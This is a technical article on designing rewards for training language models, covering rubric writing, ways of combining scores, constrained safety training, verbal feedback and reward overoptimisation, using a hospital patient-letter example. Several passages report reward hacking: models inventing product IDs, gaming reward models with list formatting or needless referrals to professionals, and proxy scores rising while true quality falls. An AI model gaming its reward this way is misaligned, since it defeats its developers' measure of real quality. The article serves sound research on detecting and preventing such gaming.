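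Human preferences can supply some of the missing information too. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) extracts criteria from examples of preferred and rejected responses. On *RubricBench*, these criteria reduced one model's gap with human criteria from 24.1 points to 0.3. The exception was safety, where human criteria remained better at capturing rare but serious distinctions, such as when a model should refuse.

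Poor criteria can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which simple model-written rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of difficult comparisons from 55.6% to 42.9%. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, had a person revise the model-written criteria, which generally made them stricter.

For the patient letter, doctors could write a good letter for each of a few dozen patients, and a model could draft criteria from those letters. The doctors would then add what the model missed and remove anything that reflects only one doctor's style. This uses their time on judgments that need medical knowledge, and the letters remain useful if the criteria change.

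*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) has useful instructions for such a model. Criteria should include values from the patient's record, so that the judge checks for a creatinine level of 0.9 mg/dL rather than just any mention of creatinine. Whenever safety is at stake, at least one criterion should check that a dangerous recommendation is absent. If doctors could reasonably dispute a conclusion, the criterion should test the reasoning instead.

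### Criteria for one prompt or for every prompt

A general criterion such as "the response contains correct information" works for any prompt, but it leaves the judge to decide what is correct. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of such criteria performed worse than criteria written for each prompt, because it left out requirements specific to the prompt.

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared general and prompt-specific criteria on a shopping assistant at Amazon. With automatic checks alone, the assistant reached a helpfulness score of 55.1. Training with general criteria raised the score to 58.7, and training with prompt-specific criteria instead raised it to 67.6. But the assistant then began to recommend duplicates and invent product IDs. Adding the general criteria back largely fixed these faults and left the score almost unchanged, at 67.8.

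The checklist team also needed a general criterion. In early experiments, its model sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The team therefore added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

The hospital could do the same. Criteria for each patient would cover the diagnosis, dose and emergency advice, while a few general criteria would cover invented facts, tone and length.

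### Rewriting the prompt so that criteria can check it

Sometimes the prompt is too vague for anyone to write good criteria. If the policy has to write "a letter about atrial fibrillation", hundreds of different letters could be good, and a rubric that lists specific content would reject many of them. Zhang, Feng and colleagues therefore rewrite prompts before writing criteria:

1. Four strong models answer the original prompt, and the system extracts the key points from their answers.
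2. A model chooses one or two key points and writes a realistic scenario in which they form the core of the answer.
3. Another check rejects scenarios that give away the answer or contradict themselves.
4. A model compares a strong response with one from the policy and writes criteria for what the policy missed.
5. A filter keeps prompts on which the policy meets 20% to 50% of the criteria.

One user asked how much testosterone is safe for men. A simple rewrite of the question required the upper limit from a particular 2018 guideline, which the policy couldn't look up. All four of the policy's responses failed all six criteria, so every advantage was zero. *QUBRIC* rewrote the question to describe a powerlifter with a testosterone level of 1,450 ng/dL and request a doctor's assessment. Ten of the 13 criteria for this version separated the responses, including one about ruling out natural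 causes.

The team also tries to put the knowledge needed for grading into the criterion. A judge can check "says that atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke" by looking for that statement, but needs medical knowledge to check "describes the risks accurately". Four judges agreed with a reference judge more on the first type of criterion, with an average Cohen's κ of 0.72 against 0.61 on the second (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Only 59 of the 5,386 criteria were of the second type, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

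The main experiment trained a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO.

| Training | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0 | 51.6 | 84.0 |
| Rubrics for the original prompts | 68.6 | 51.2 | 80.4 |
| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 | 78.5 |
| *QUBRIC* without the difficulty filter | 69.7 | 56.1 | 82.8 |
| Full *QUBRIC* | 76.5 | 58.9 | 82.3 |

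Rubrics for the original prompts made the model slightly worse. On hard prompts, the filter matters as much as the rewriting, because without it the model also fell below its starting score. Even full *QUBRIC* lowered the IFEval score, so a builder who needs exact formatting should test formatting separately.

The gains carried over to legal, moral and narrative reasoning, where the average score rose from 56.4 to 62.7. Each result comes from a single run, and model judges graded two of the three tests. On the narrative test, which has fixed answers, the score rose from 64.5 to 68.8.

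### Researching a topic before writing criteria

A model that writes criteria from memory can miss recent findings or repeat its own errors. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have the model research the topic first. Their system, DR-Rubric, searches in several rounds for facts, requirements and common mistakes, and each search can build on earlier findings. It then turns the evidence into a rubric of separate yes-or-no criteria. Unlike most rubrics, this one doesn't weight its criteria, so the reward is the share of them that a response meets.

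*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also attaches the supporting evidence to each factual criterion. The judge can then check a claim against a source instead of relying on memory.

Mei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and compared rubrics written by different authors. ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench test models on research tasks, while GPQA and MMLU-Pro test them on expert knowledge and reasoning.

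| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| Training data's own criteria | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 with research | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini with research | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| The trained model itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 78.0 |

GPT-5's rubrics did about as well on the research tasks as the criteria that came with the training data. This supports using a model to write rubrics when it has access to good sources. But the comparison changed only who wrote the rubrics, not whether the writer did research, so it doesn't show how much the research contributed.

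The last row is encouraging for builders who can't afford a stronger model, although the result comes from three rounds of 1,000 prompts. Self-written rubrics also have a limit. When the team continued with a larger model, its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 by the fourth round.

More criteria did not consistently help. With 40 to 50 criteria per prompt instead of 5 to 8, the average on research tasks rose from 48.7 to 50.6, while the average on expert reasoning fell from 72.8 to 69.0. With 15 to 25 criteria, both averages were lower than with 5 to 8.

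### Marking the criteria

Yes-or-no marks suit criteria that a letter clearly meets or fails, such as stating the right dose. Other criteria can be partly met. If a letter says "seek help if you feel unwell", a judge might accept it as emergency advice on one reading and reject it on the next, which changes the score by 3/12. The builder can split the criterion in two, one for naming the symptoms and one for telling the patient to call an ambulance, or allow a middle mark. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains research agents, uses marks of 0, 0.5 and 1, while *DEEPRUBRIC* describes five levels from 0 to 4.

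Finer scales can require the judge to score each item more times. The checklist study used a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged 25 scores per item, which took 92 hours on eight GPUs. Averaging five scores took 40 hours and gave similar results on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for requirements about content and context.

Programs should mark any criteria they can check exactly, such as word limits. In the checklist study, combining programs with the judge gave a score of 75.3 on FollowBench, compared with 73.8 for the judge alone and 73.6 without the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) restricts which programs a rubric's author may use, so that the author can't turn a matter of opinion into a true-or-false statement and treat it as an objective check.

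A judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with marking each criterion separately and adding up the weights, and the overall mark gave the best results. Fixed weights can work poorly because criteria often depend on one another. Explaining how to take the tablets is little use if the letter names the wrong tablets, but a weighted sum still gives credit for the explanation.

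Marking each criterion separately also shows exactly why a letter lost points, and it lets a builder change a weight without changing the judge's instructions. But it takes more judge calls if each criterion has its own. For the patient letter, separate marks for facts and safety seem worth the extra calls, while one overall mark may be enough for style.

A rubric's coverage may matter more than its exact weights. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that showed each criterion's importance, the HealthBench score was 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Removing the criteria about faults made no difference, perhaps because the model's criteria missed the faults that mattered. Keeping only the essential criteria reduced the score to 34.9%.

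### Testing a rubric before training

The lawyers' rubric scores in JudgmentBench barely recovered the intended order of the documents, partly because most criteria did not distinguish between them. A builder can check for this problem before training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) has experts grade a sample of outputs (rewritten search queries), turns their grading into weighted criteria, and checks that the resulting scores match the experts' ranking. Training begins only once the rubric separates the best outputs from ordinary ones.

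The hospital can do this with letters that its doctors have already ranked, setting some aside when writing the criteria. It should also grade several letters from the current policy for each patient. A criterion that all of them meet may still be worth keeping as a safeguard, but one that all of them fail may require information the policy doesn't have access to.

The judge needs a separate test, because judges differ in how strict they are. Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared five judges' marks with human marks on 100 criteria. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 responses and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and failed 13. The human markers had seen the judges' marks, which may have influenced their own. The checklist team argues that wrongly passing a response often does more harm in training than wrongly failing one. A judge that accepts vague emergency advice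 is therefore a worse choice for the hospital than one that sometimes rejects a clear warning.

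## Combining several scores into one decision

When a rubric has separate scores for accuracy, clarity and tone, the self-improvement loop still needs a rule for picking the better draft. Most rubrics use a weighted sum, but other rules can lead to a different choice from the same scores.

Suppose the hospital wants an article about atrial fibrillation for its patient magazine, where originality matters too. A judge scores three drafts from 0 to 1 on each quality.

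| Draft | Accuracy | Clarity | Originality | Mean | Geometric mean | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Draft A has the highest mean, C has the highest geometric mean, and B has the highest minimum score. All three are on the Pareto front, because each draft beats each of the others on at least one quality.

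### How each rule trades one quality for another

With a mean, a tenth of a point on one quality makes up for a tenth on any other, however high or low the scores are. Draft A trails B by 0.50 on originality but leads by 0.35 on both accuracy and clarity, which is enough to win. Weights change how much of one quality makes up for another, but that amount still doesn't depend on how good the draft is. B has the highest total with weights of 40% for accuracy, 10% for clarity and 50% for originality, while C has the highest with 20%, 30% and 50%. Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the drafts can justify any of the three, so the builder should set them first.

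The geometric mean responds to percentage changes in each score instead of point changes. Raising draft A's originality from 0.10 to 0.11 is a 10% gain, which roughly offsets a fall in accuracy from 0.95 to 0.86. A gain of a given number of points therefore helps most on a draft's weakest quality, and a zero on any quality makes the whole score zero.

If the combined score is the worst individual score, a high score on one dimension can't make up for a low score on another. Raising B's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.90 would leave its combined score at 0.60, so a loop that used only this rule would not reward the improvement. The builder can fix this by using the mean to break ties.

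The rules also depend on the judge's scale in different ways. If the judge scored originality from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the ranking by mean would stay the same, but A would have the highest geometric mean. The geometric mean makes sense only if zero means that the quality is absent. Ranking by the worst score requires 0.6 for clarity to be as good as 0.6 for accuracy. If a stricter judge marked every draft 0.2 lower on clarity, C would win under this rule instead of B.

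### A balanced letter that no weights can select

Changing the weights could make any of the three drafts win, but this isn't always possible. Suppose a judge scores three patient letters on frankness and kindness. Letter X scores (1, 0), Y scores (0, 1) and Z scores (0.4, 0.4). If frankness has weight w and kindness has weight 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1, the totals are

- X: w
- Y: 1 − w
- Z: 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4

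Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, the larger of them is at least 0.5, so either X or Y always beats Z. Under the geometric mean, Z wins with a score of 0.4, while X and Y each score 0.

A weighted sum can select a letter only if no mix of the others does better on every quality. If the hospital sent X to half its patients and Y to the other half, its letters would average 0.5 on both qualities, which beats Z, so a weighted sum wouldn't select Z. The mix would be the right choice if only the average mattered, but every patient would get a letter that is either brutal or evasive.

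This also affects a search that is still in progress. A few more edits might improve Z to (0.6, 0.6), which beats X and Y under equal weights, but a loop that keeps only the highest weighted total would already have discarded Z.

### Gates

A gate disqualifies any candidate that scores below a threshold on a given quality, so high scores on other qualities can't make up for it. If the magazine requires at least 0.3 for originality, A drops out and C has the highest mean of the remaining drafts. If it also requires 0.55 for accuracy, only B is left. Thresholds can therefore matter as much as weights, and someone has to be able to justify them.

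A gate works best for a requirement like giving the correct dose, where failure makes the letter unusable and doing more than passing adds nothing. It works badly when quality improves gradually, because scores of 0.549 and 0.551 then lead to opposite decisions even though the difference is probably noise.

In training, the simplest gate gives a reward of zero to every response that fails. If all the responses in a group fail, their rewards are identical and don't distinguish near misses from worse failures. To avoid this, the builder can first train the policy on good examples until some responses pass.

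A search also gives a faulty gate many chances to fail. If a judge misses dangerous advice 5% of the time and the loop proposes 20 dangerous letters, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the judge's errors are independent. A safety score may need one gate for harmful answers and another for refusing too many harmless requests, alongside a geometric mean weighted by coverage.

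### Limits on an average

The hospital rule described earlier allows at most 5% of letters to omit the warning about bleeding. This is a limit on an average, which no fixed penalty could reproduce. Constrained training handles such limits by adjusting the penalty as it goes.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to make a chatbot both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each response as safe or unsafe. The team trained a reward model R on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model C on the safety data. The safe-or-unsafe labels gave the cost model a meaningful zero, which a plain Bradley-Terry model lacks, so a positive cost means a response is harmful and a negative cost means it is safe.

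Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. That is hard to guarantee in training, so the team limited the average instead:

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. (*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the limit as average C ≤ d, so there a larger d makes it looser.) The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, which can't be negative:

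minimise over the policy, and maximise over λ: −(average R) + λ × (average C + d)

Training alternates between the two. The policy is updated to increase the reward minus λ times the cost. Then λ rises if the average cost is over the limit and falls if it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also process images, gives the update as

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α × λ × (amount over the limit)

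where α sets the speed of adjustment. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and the average cost is 0.5 over the limit, λ rises to about 1.05. If the cost is 0.5 under the limit, λ falls to about 0.95. That version also divides both terms by 1 + λ, so that at λ = 3 the reward gets a quarter of the total weight and the cost gets three quarters.

At any moment, the policy is still learning from a weighted sum. The builder decides how much harm is acceptable on average, and the algorithm finds the weight, λ, that achieves it. This is often easier than guessing λ, because people can discuss an acceptable rate of harm more sensibly than the value of a weight.

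Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, collecting new data each time. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. From the second round on, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers, so the method alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The team also compared one round of the method with seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the adjustable penalty, according to GPT-4. Testing more values between 1 and 2 might have narrowed the gap.

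Asking about helpfulness and safety separately also made the crowdworkers more consistent. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when asked for one overall preference. A builder can get this benefit without using the Lagrangian.

A limit on the average cost can hide serious individual failures. If nine letters have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, which looks safe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes successors that address this type of weakness, including HC-RLHF, which requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. The hospital still needs a final gate on each letter, because even a 2.45% rate of harmful responses is about one in 41.

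### Making a sum behave like "and"

Sometimes a builder wants a response to be good on every quality but has no natural threshold for a gate. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change each reward before adding it up. They call a response good on a quality if it would beat a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of this is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards, so the combined score for two qualities is

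u = log sigmoid(r₁ − ref₁) + log sigmoid(r₂ − ref₂)

Adding the logarithms of the chances gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgments of the two qualities are independent, that product is the chance that the response is good on both.

The paper's example compares two responses:

| | Beats reference on first quality | Beats reference on second quality | Sum of raw reward differences | Chance of being good on both |
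|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 81% |
| Response 2 | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The raw sum is the same for both responses, because the rise from 90% to 99% on the second quality offsets the fall from 90% to 45% on the first. The transformed sum is higher for the response with 90% on both, and it always gives the same ranking as the geometric mean of the two chances.

The transformation also reduces the reward for improving a response that is already good. Consider one response that beats the reference 99.9% of the time and another that beats it 99% of the time, with a penalty of strength 1 for moving away from the starting model. With raw rewards, training multiplies the first response's probability by ten times as much as the second's. With transformed rewards, it multiplies it by only 1.01 times as much. The policy therefore gains less from exploiting errors in the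 reward model's highest scores.

Someone still has to set priorities by choosing the references. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of a high score among the starting model's own responses to each prompt. When they combined the two qualities, they set both references relative to the starting model's typical scores. A low reference is easy to beat, so training soon shifts toward improving the other quality.

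The team trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often than the best of nine weighted sums at every distance from the starting model. It did so even when the model had changed too little for much reward hacking, which suggests that the "and" effect helps on its own. In tests on one quality at a time, the transformation also reduced known shortcuts, such as formatting every answer as a list or telling people to see a professional. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have missed the same faults they did.

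The independence assumption can fail. If the readers who find a letter unhelpful are also the ones who find it harmful, the share of readers who find it both helpful and harmless is higher than the product of the two scores.

### Scores with different spreads

A quality can influence a weighted sum far more than its weight suggests, because its influence within a group of responses depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, warns that high-variance rewards can dominate both the sum and the advantages GRPO computes from it.

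Suppose a program gives a patient letter 1 point for stating the correct dose, and a judge marks its clarity out of 10. The builder adds the two scores, thinking this gives them equal weight.

| Letter | Correct dose | Clarity | Advantage: add, then normalise | Advantage: normalise, then add | As before, but clarity counts only if the dose is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −1.34 | −0.26 | +1.77 |
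| 2 | 1 | 5 | −0.45 | +0.37 | +2.21 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | +1.34 | +0.26 | −1.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | +0.45 | −0.37 | −1.99 |

With the plain sum, training makes both letters with the wrong dose more likely. Applying GRPO's normalisation to each score before adding them gives the dose and clarity equal influence, but letter 3 still has a positive advantage despite its wrong dose. Only the method in the last column solves this, because it gives the dose priority by using it as a gate on clarity.

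Normalising a sum can also remove information. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that writes two responses, each of which earns one point for each of two requirements it meets. The responses total 0 and 1 in one group, and 0 and 2 in another. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is twice as large in the second group, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 in both (using the sample standard deviation). A response that meets both requirements therefore gets no more credit than one that meets only one.

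### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), which Liu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, has three steps:

1. Normalise each reward separately within the group of responses to the same prompt.
2. Add the results, with weights if some qualities matter more.
3. Normalise the totals across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

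After the second step, the group with totals of 0 and 1 has advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and the group with totals of 0 and 2 has −1.41 and +1.41. The response that meets both requirements now gets twice as much credit as the one that meets only one.

Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO helps when three responses have equal totals for different reasons, but their example gives GDPO no training signal either. The first two responses meet only one requirement and the third meets only the other, so the separate advantages cancel exactly when added with equal weights.

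The team trained models to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation is a simpler remedy that also separates the two groups above, but the model trained this way formatted 0% of its answers correctly.

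Another experiment used one reward for correct answers to maths problems and another for answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. With both GRPO and GDPO, the model earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, but reducing it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

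The team then gave the length reward only to correct answers. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult maths competition:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
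| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate rewards, both GRPO and GDPO made the model less accurate than before training. Making the length reward conditional raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, more than the 2.9 points gained by switching from GRPO to GDPO. It also made the effects of changing the weight more predictable. A builder should therefore decide which qualities are worthless without others before adjusting any weights.

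The abstract of *GDPO* says that the method consistently outperforms GRPO, but the detailed results are more mixed. With separate rewards, GRPO was slightly more accurate on some of the easier maths tests. GDPO's advantage is clearest when accuracy and length are considered together. Other teams have adopted GDPO. For example, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent with a weighted sum of separately normalised rewards.

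Separate normalisation can exaggerate small differences in subjective scores. A difference of a tenth of a point for clarity, which would hardly matter in a plain sum, can count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong dose. Builders who use GDPO with a noisy judge should therefore round the scores first.

### Keeping the scores apart during the search

A search that keeps a Pareto front can retain candidates like Z, which no weighted sum would select but which may lead to better ones.

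*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to improving prompts. It runs a prompt on a few tasks. A language model then reads the transcripts and any error messages, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, the system adds it to a pool and tests it on a validation set.

GEPA compares prompts task by task, so the dimensions of its Pareto front are individual tasks, not qualities like accuracy and kindness. A prompt is eligible for revision if it has the best score on at least one validation task and no other prompt dominates it. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random, with each eligible prompt's chance proportional to the number of tasks on which it scores best. If one prompt writes the best letter for six patients, another for three and a third for one, with no ties, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%.

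The team tested this choice while keeping the rest of the system fixed. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score over four benchmarks rose by 12.4 points with the Pareto front, 6.1 points when the system always revised the best prompt so far, and 5.1 points when it kept the top four. Always revising the best prompt tended to use up the budget on small changes to a single strategy. These results lend some support to the AlphaEvolve team's view that varied candidates help a search.

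GEPA uses a Pareto front to guide its search, but once the budget runs out, it returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. A hospital that selected prompts this way for accuracy and kindness would have to decide how to average the two scores.

*MOAE* (multi-objective agent evolution; Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the final choice to whoever deploys the agent. It scores each attempt at a request on three objectives: how well the agent completed the task, how soundly it used its tools and evidence (trajectory quality), and how much untrusted content influenced it (safety risk). The first attempt is followed by two rounds of three revisions, one per objective, for seven attempts in total. Each revision starts from an attempt that is strong on that revision's objective, and a language model uses the evaluator's criticism to rewrite the agent's instructions. The archive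 keeps every attempt that no other attempt dominates.

The deployer's rule then chooses one attempt. In the experiments, it rejected any attempt that was worse than the first on task performance or safety. Among the rest, it chose the one with the highest trajectory quality, breaking ties by safety and then task performance. If no revision qualified, it returned the first attempt.

These are the results on 180 travel-planning requests with Google's Gemma-4-31B:

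| Method | Task score | Trajectory quality | Safety risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.748 | 0.962 | 0.304 |
| Seven independent attempts | 0.816 | 0.967 | 0.280 |
| Search using an equally weighted sum | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.207 |
| MOAE, deployer's rule | 0.844 | 0.974 | 0.208 |
| MOAE, best task score | 0.871 | 0.983 | 0.247 |
| MOAE, lowest safety risk | 0.650 | 0.913 | 0.063 |

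The last three rows come from the same search. A deployer who decides that safety matters more can pick a different attempt without rerunning the search, whereas with fixed weights they would usually have to start over. They can also see that the safest attempts have much lower task scores.

The evidence that the archive itself helps is weaker. The weighted-sum search is an easy baseline to beat, because seven independent attempts had higher task scores than it did on all three models the team tested. Removing the archive only reduced the gain in task score from 0.096 to 0.087, while removing the targeted revisions reduced it to 0.044. All these searches used about seven times as many tokens as a single attempt.

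A Pareto front becomes less selective as the number of qualities grows. If two candidates have random, independent scores on m qualities, the chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ. That is 25% for three qualities and 0.2% for ten, so with a ten-item rubric the loop would keep almost every candidate. The hospital could group its criteria into three or four qualities before building a front, then let a doctor choose from the letters that remain.

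### Keeping the written criticism

Even a full set of scores doesn't show how to improve a draft. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes a cake but wants more cherries in it. If the judge records only "4/5", the baker may have to bake many more cakes to find out that the judge wants more cherries.

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses written explanations as well as preferences to improve a text. A language model proposes a new version, and an evaluator compares it with the best so far, returning a preference and an explanation of what is better and what to improve. The new version replaces the old one only if the evaluator prefers it, but the system saves the explanation either way and includes it in later prompts. A pairwise preference therefore still decides which version is kept, and the explanations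 only affect which versions the model proposes.

In one experiment, the system designed drug molecules, which chemists can write as text. The score combined how strongly a simulator predicted that a molecule would bind to a protein with a measure of how drug-like it was:

score = binding strength − 10 × (1 − drug-likeness)

Stanford AI Lab compares two molecules using a score in which 0.1 of drug-likeness counts as much as one unit of binding strength. The first molecule has a binding strength of 6.8 and drug-likeness of 0.824, and the second has 7.1 and 0.714. The first scores 5.0 and the second 4.2, even though the second binds better. According to the written feedback, the second binds better because it contains a basic amine, a chemical group missing from the first. A chemist would try adding that group to the first molecule, but could not get that idea from the two scores alone.

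Lee and colleagues tested how much the feedback mattered, averaging the best scores over six proteins:

| Feedback to the proposer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full written feedback | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None (independent proposals) | 8.13 |
| Explanations shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Knowing only which molecule was better helped very little. The full feedback also included chemical measurements and similar molecules from databases, so the gain comes from this extra information as well as from explaining the verdict. According to Stanford AI Lab, the method needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulator runs than a reinforcement learning system built for designing molecules. On prompts, the method performed about as well as GEPA, which also learns from written feedback.

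A model can also learn from criticism without using a reward to update its weights. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" might both be reduced to a score of 0.8. They train a model to reproduce each response from the request and the criticism the response received. A user can then add the criticism they want the response to earn, such as "correct and clear", and the model writes a response to match. In further training, the model writes responses aimed at favourable criticism and learns from the criticism they actually receive.

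This method averaged 38.7% on five maths benchmarks, effectively tying with GRPO at 38.4%. Luo and colleagues say it needs no verifier, conversion to a score, or data filtering. But in the experiment, they chose the first training examples by whether the answers were correct, and used numerical scores to decide which criticism counted as favourable. Maths problems also have known answers, so the result doesn't show that the method works for tasks without them, such as writing a patient letter.

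Criticism can also be wrong. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that arranges methods by how much of the criticism they keep, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow even mistaken ones. Loops like Feedback Descent have some protection because they accept a revision only if the evaluator prefers it. In Luo and colleagues' method, the person who writes the desired criticism makes the final choice. When that criticism praised short answers, the responses kept getting shorter and training became unstable until the team removed all comments about length.

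## Detecting when the reward rises and quality does not

Suppose the hospital trains a model on its rubric for letters about atrial fibrillation, and the average score rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The letters may have improved. But the judge may also be giving credit for emergency advice that isn't there, or the letters may meet every criterion and still be too long for patients to finish. The training log looks the same in each case, so the builder needs evidence from outside the training loop.

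### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy optimises a learned reward. They could not collect enough human judgements for this, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised policies against them. The gold model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

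They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which shows how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits the resulting gain in quality with the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the distribution of selected responses and the original policy. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and a larger β makes quality decline sooner. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so if the gain peaked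 at 16 responses, it would be gone at about 4,200.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence from the starting model as one with 1.2 billion. Penalizing that divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

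The decline in quality suggests that the proxy makes larger or more systematic errors on the outputs that score highest. Ordinary noise can't explain it. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, quality would keep rising, by half as much as the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent it and may have made it worse.

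Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the divergence the builder allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The builder should let K grow with the logarithm, because a smaller K misses possible improvement and a larger one risks overoptimising. A curve of this shape fitted the results of experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. More data raises the ceiling slowly: if p is close to 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%.

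### The same curve with rubrics

Rubric scores rise and fall in this way too. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a difficult part of HealthBench held out from training.

The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. In a second run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The reward on the training rubrics averaged 98% late in the medical run and 95% late in the science run, so anyone tracking only that reward would have missed the declines.

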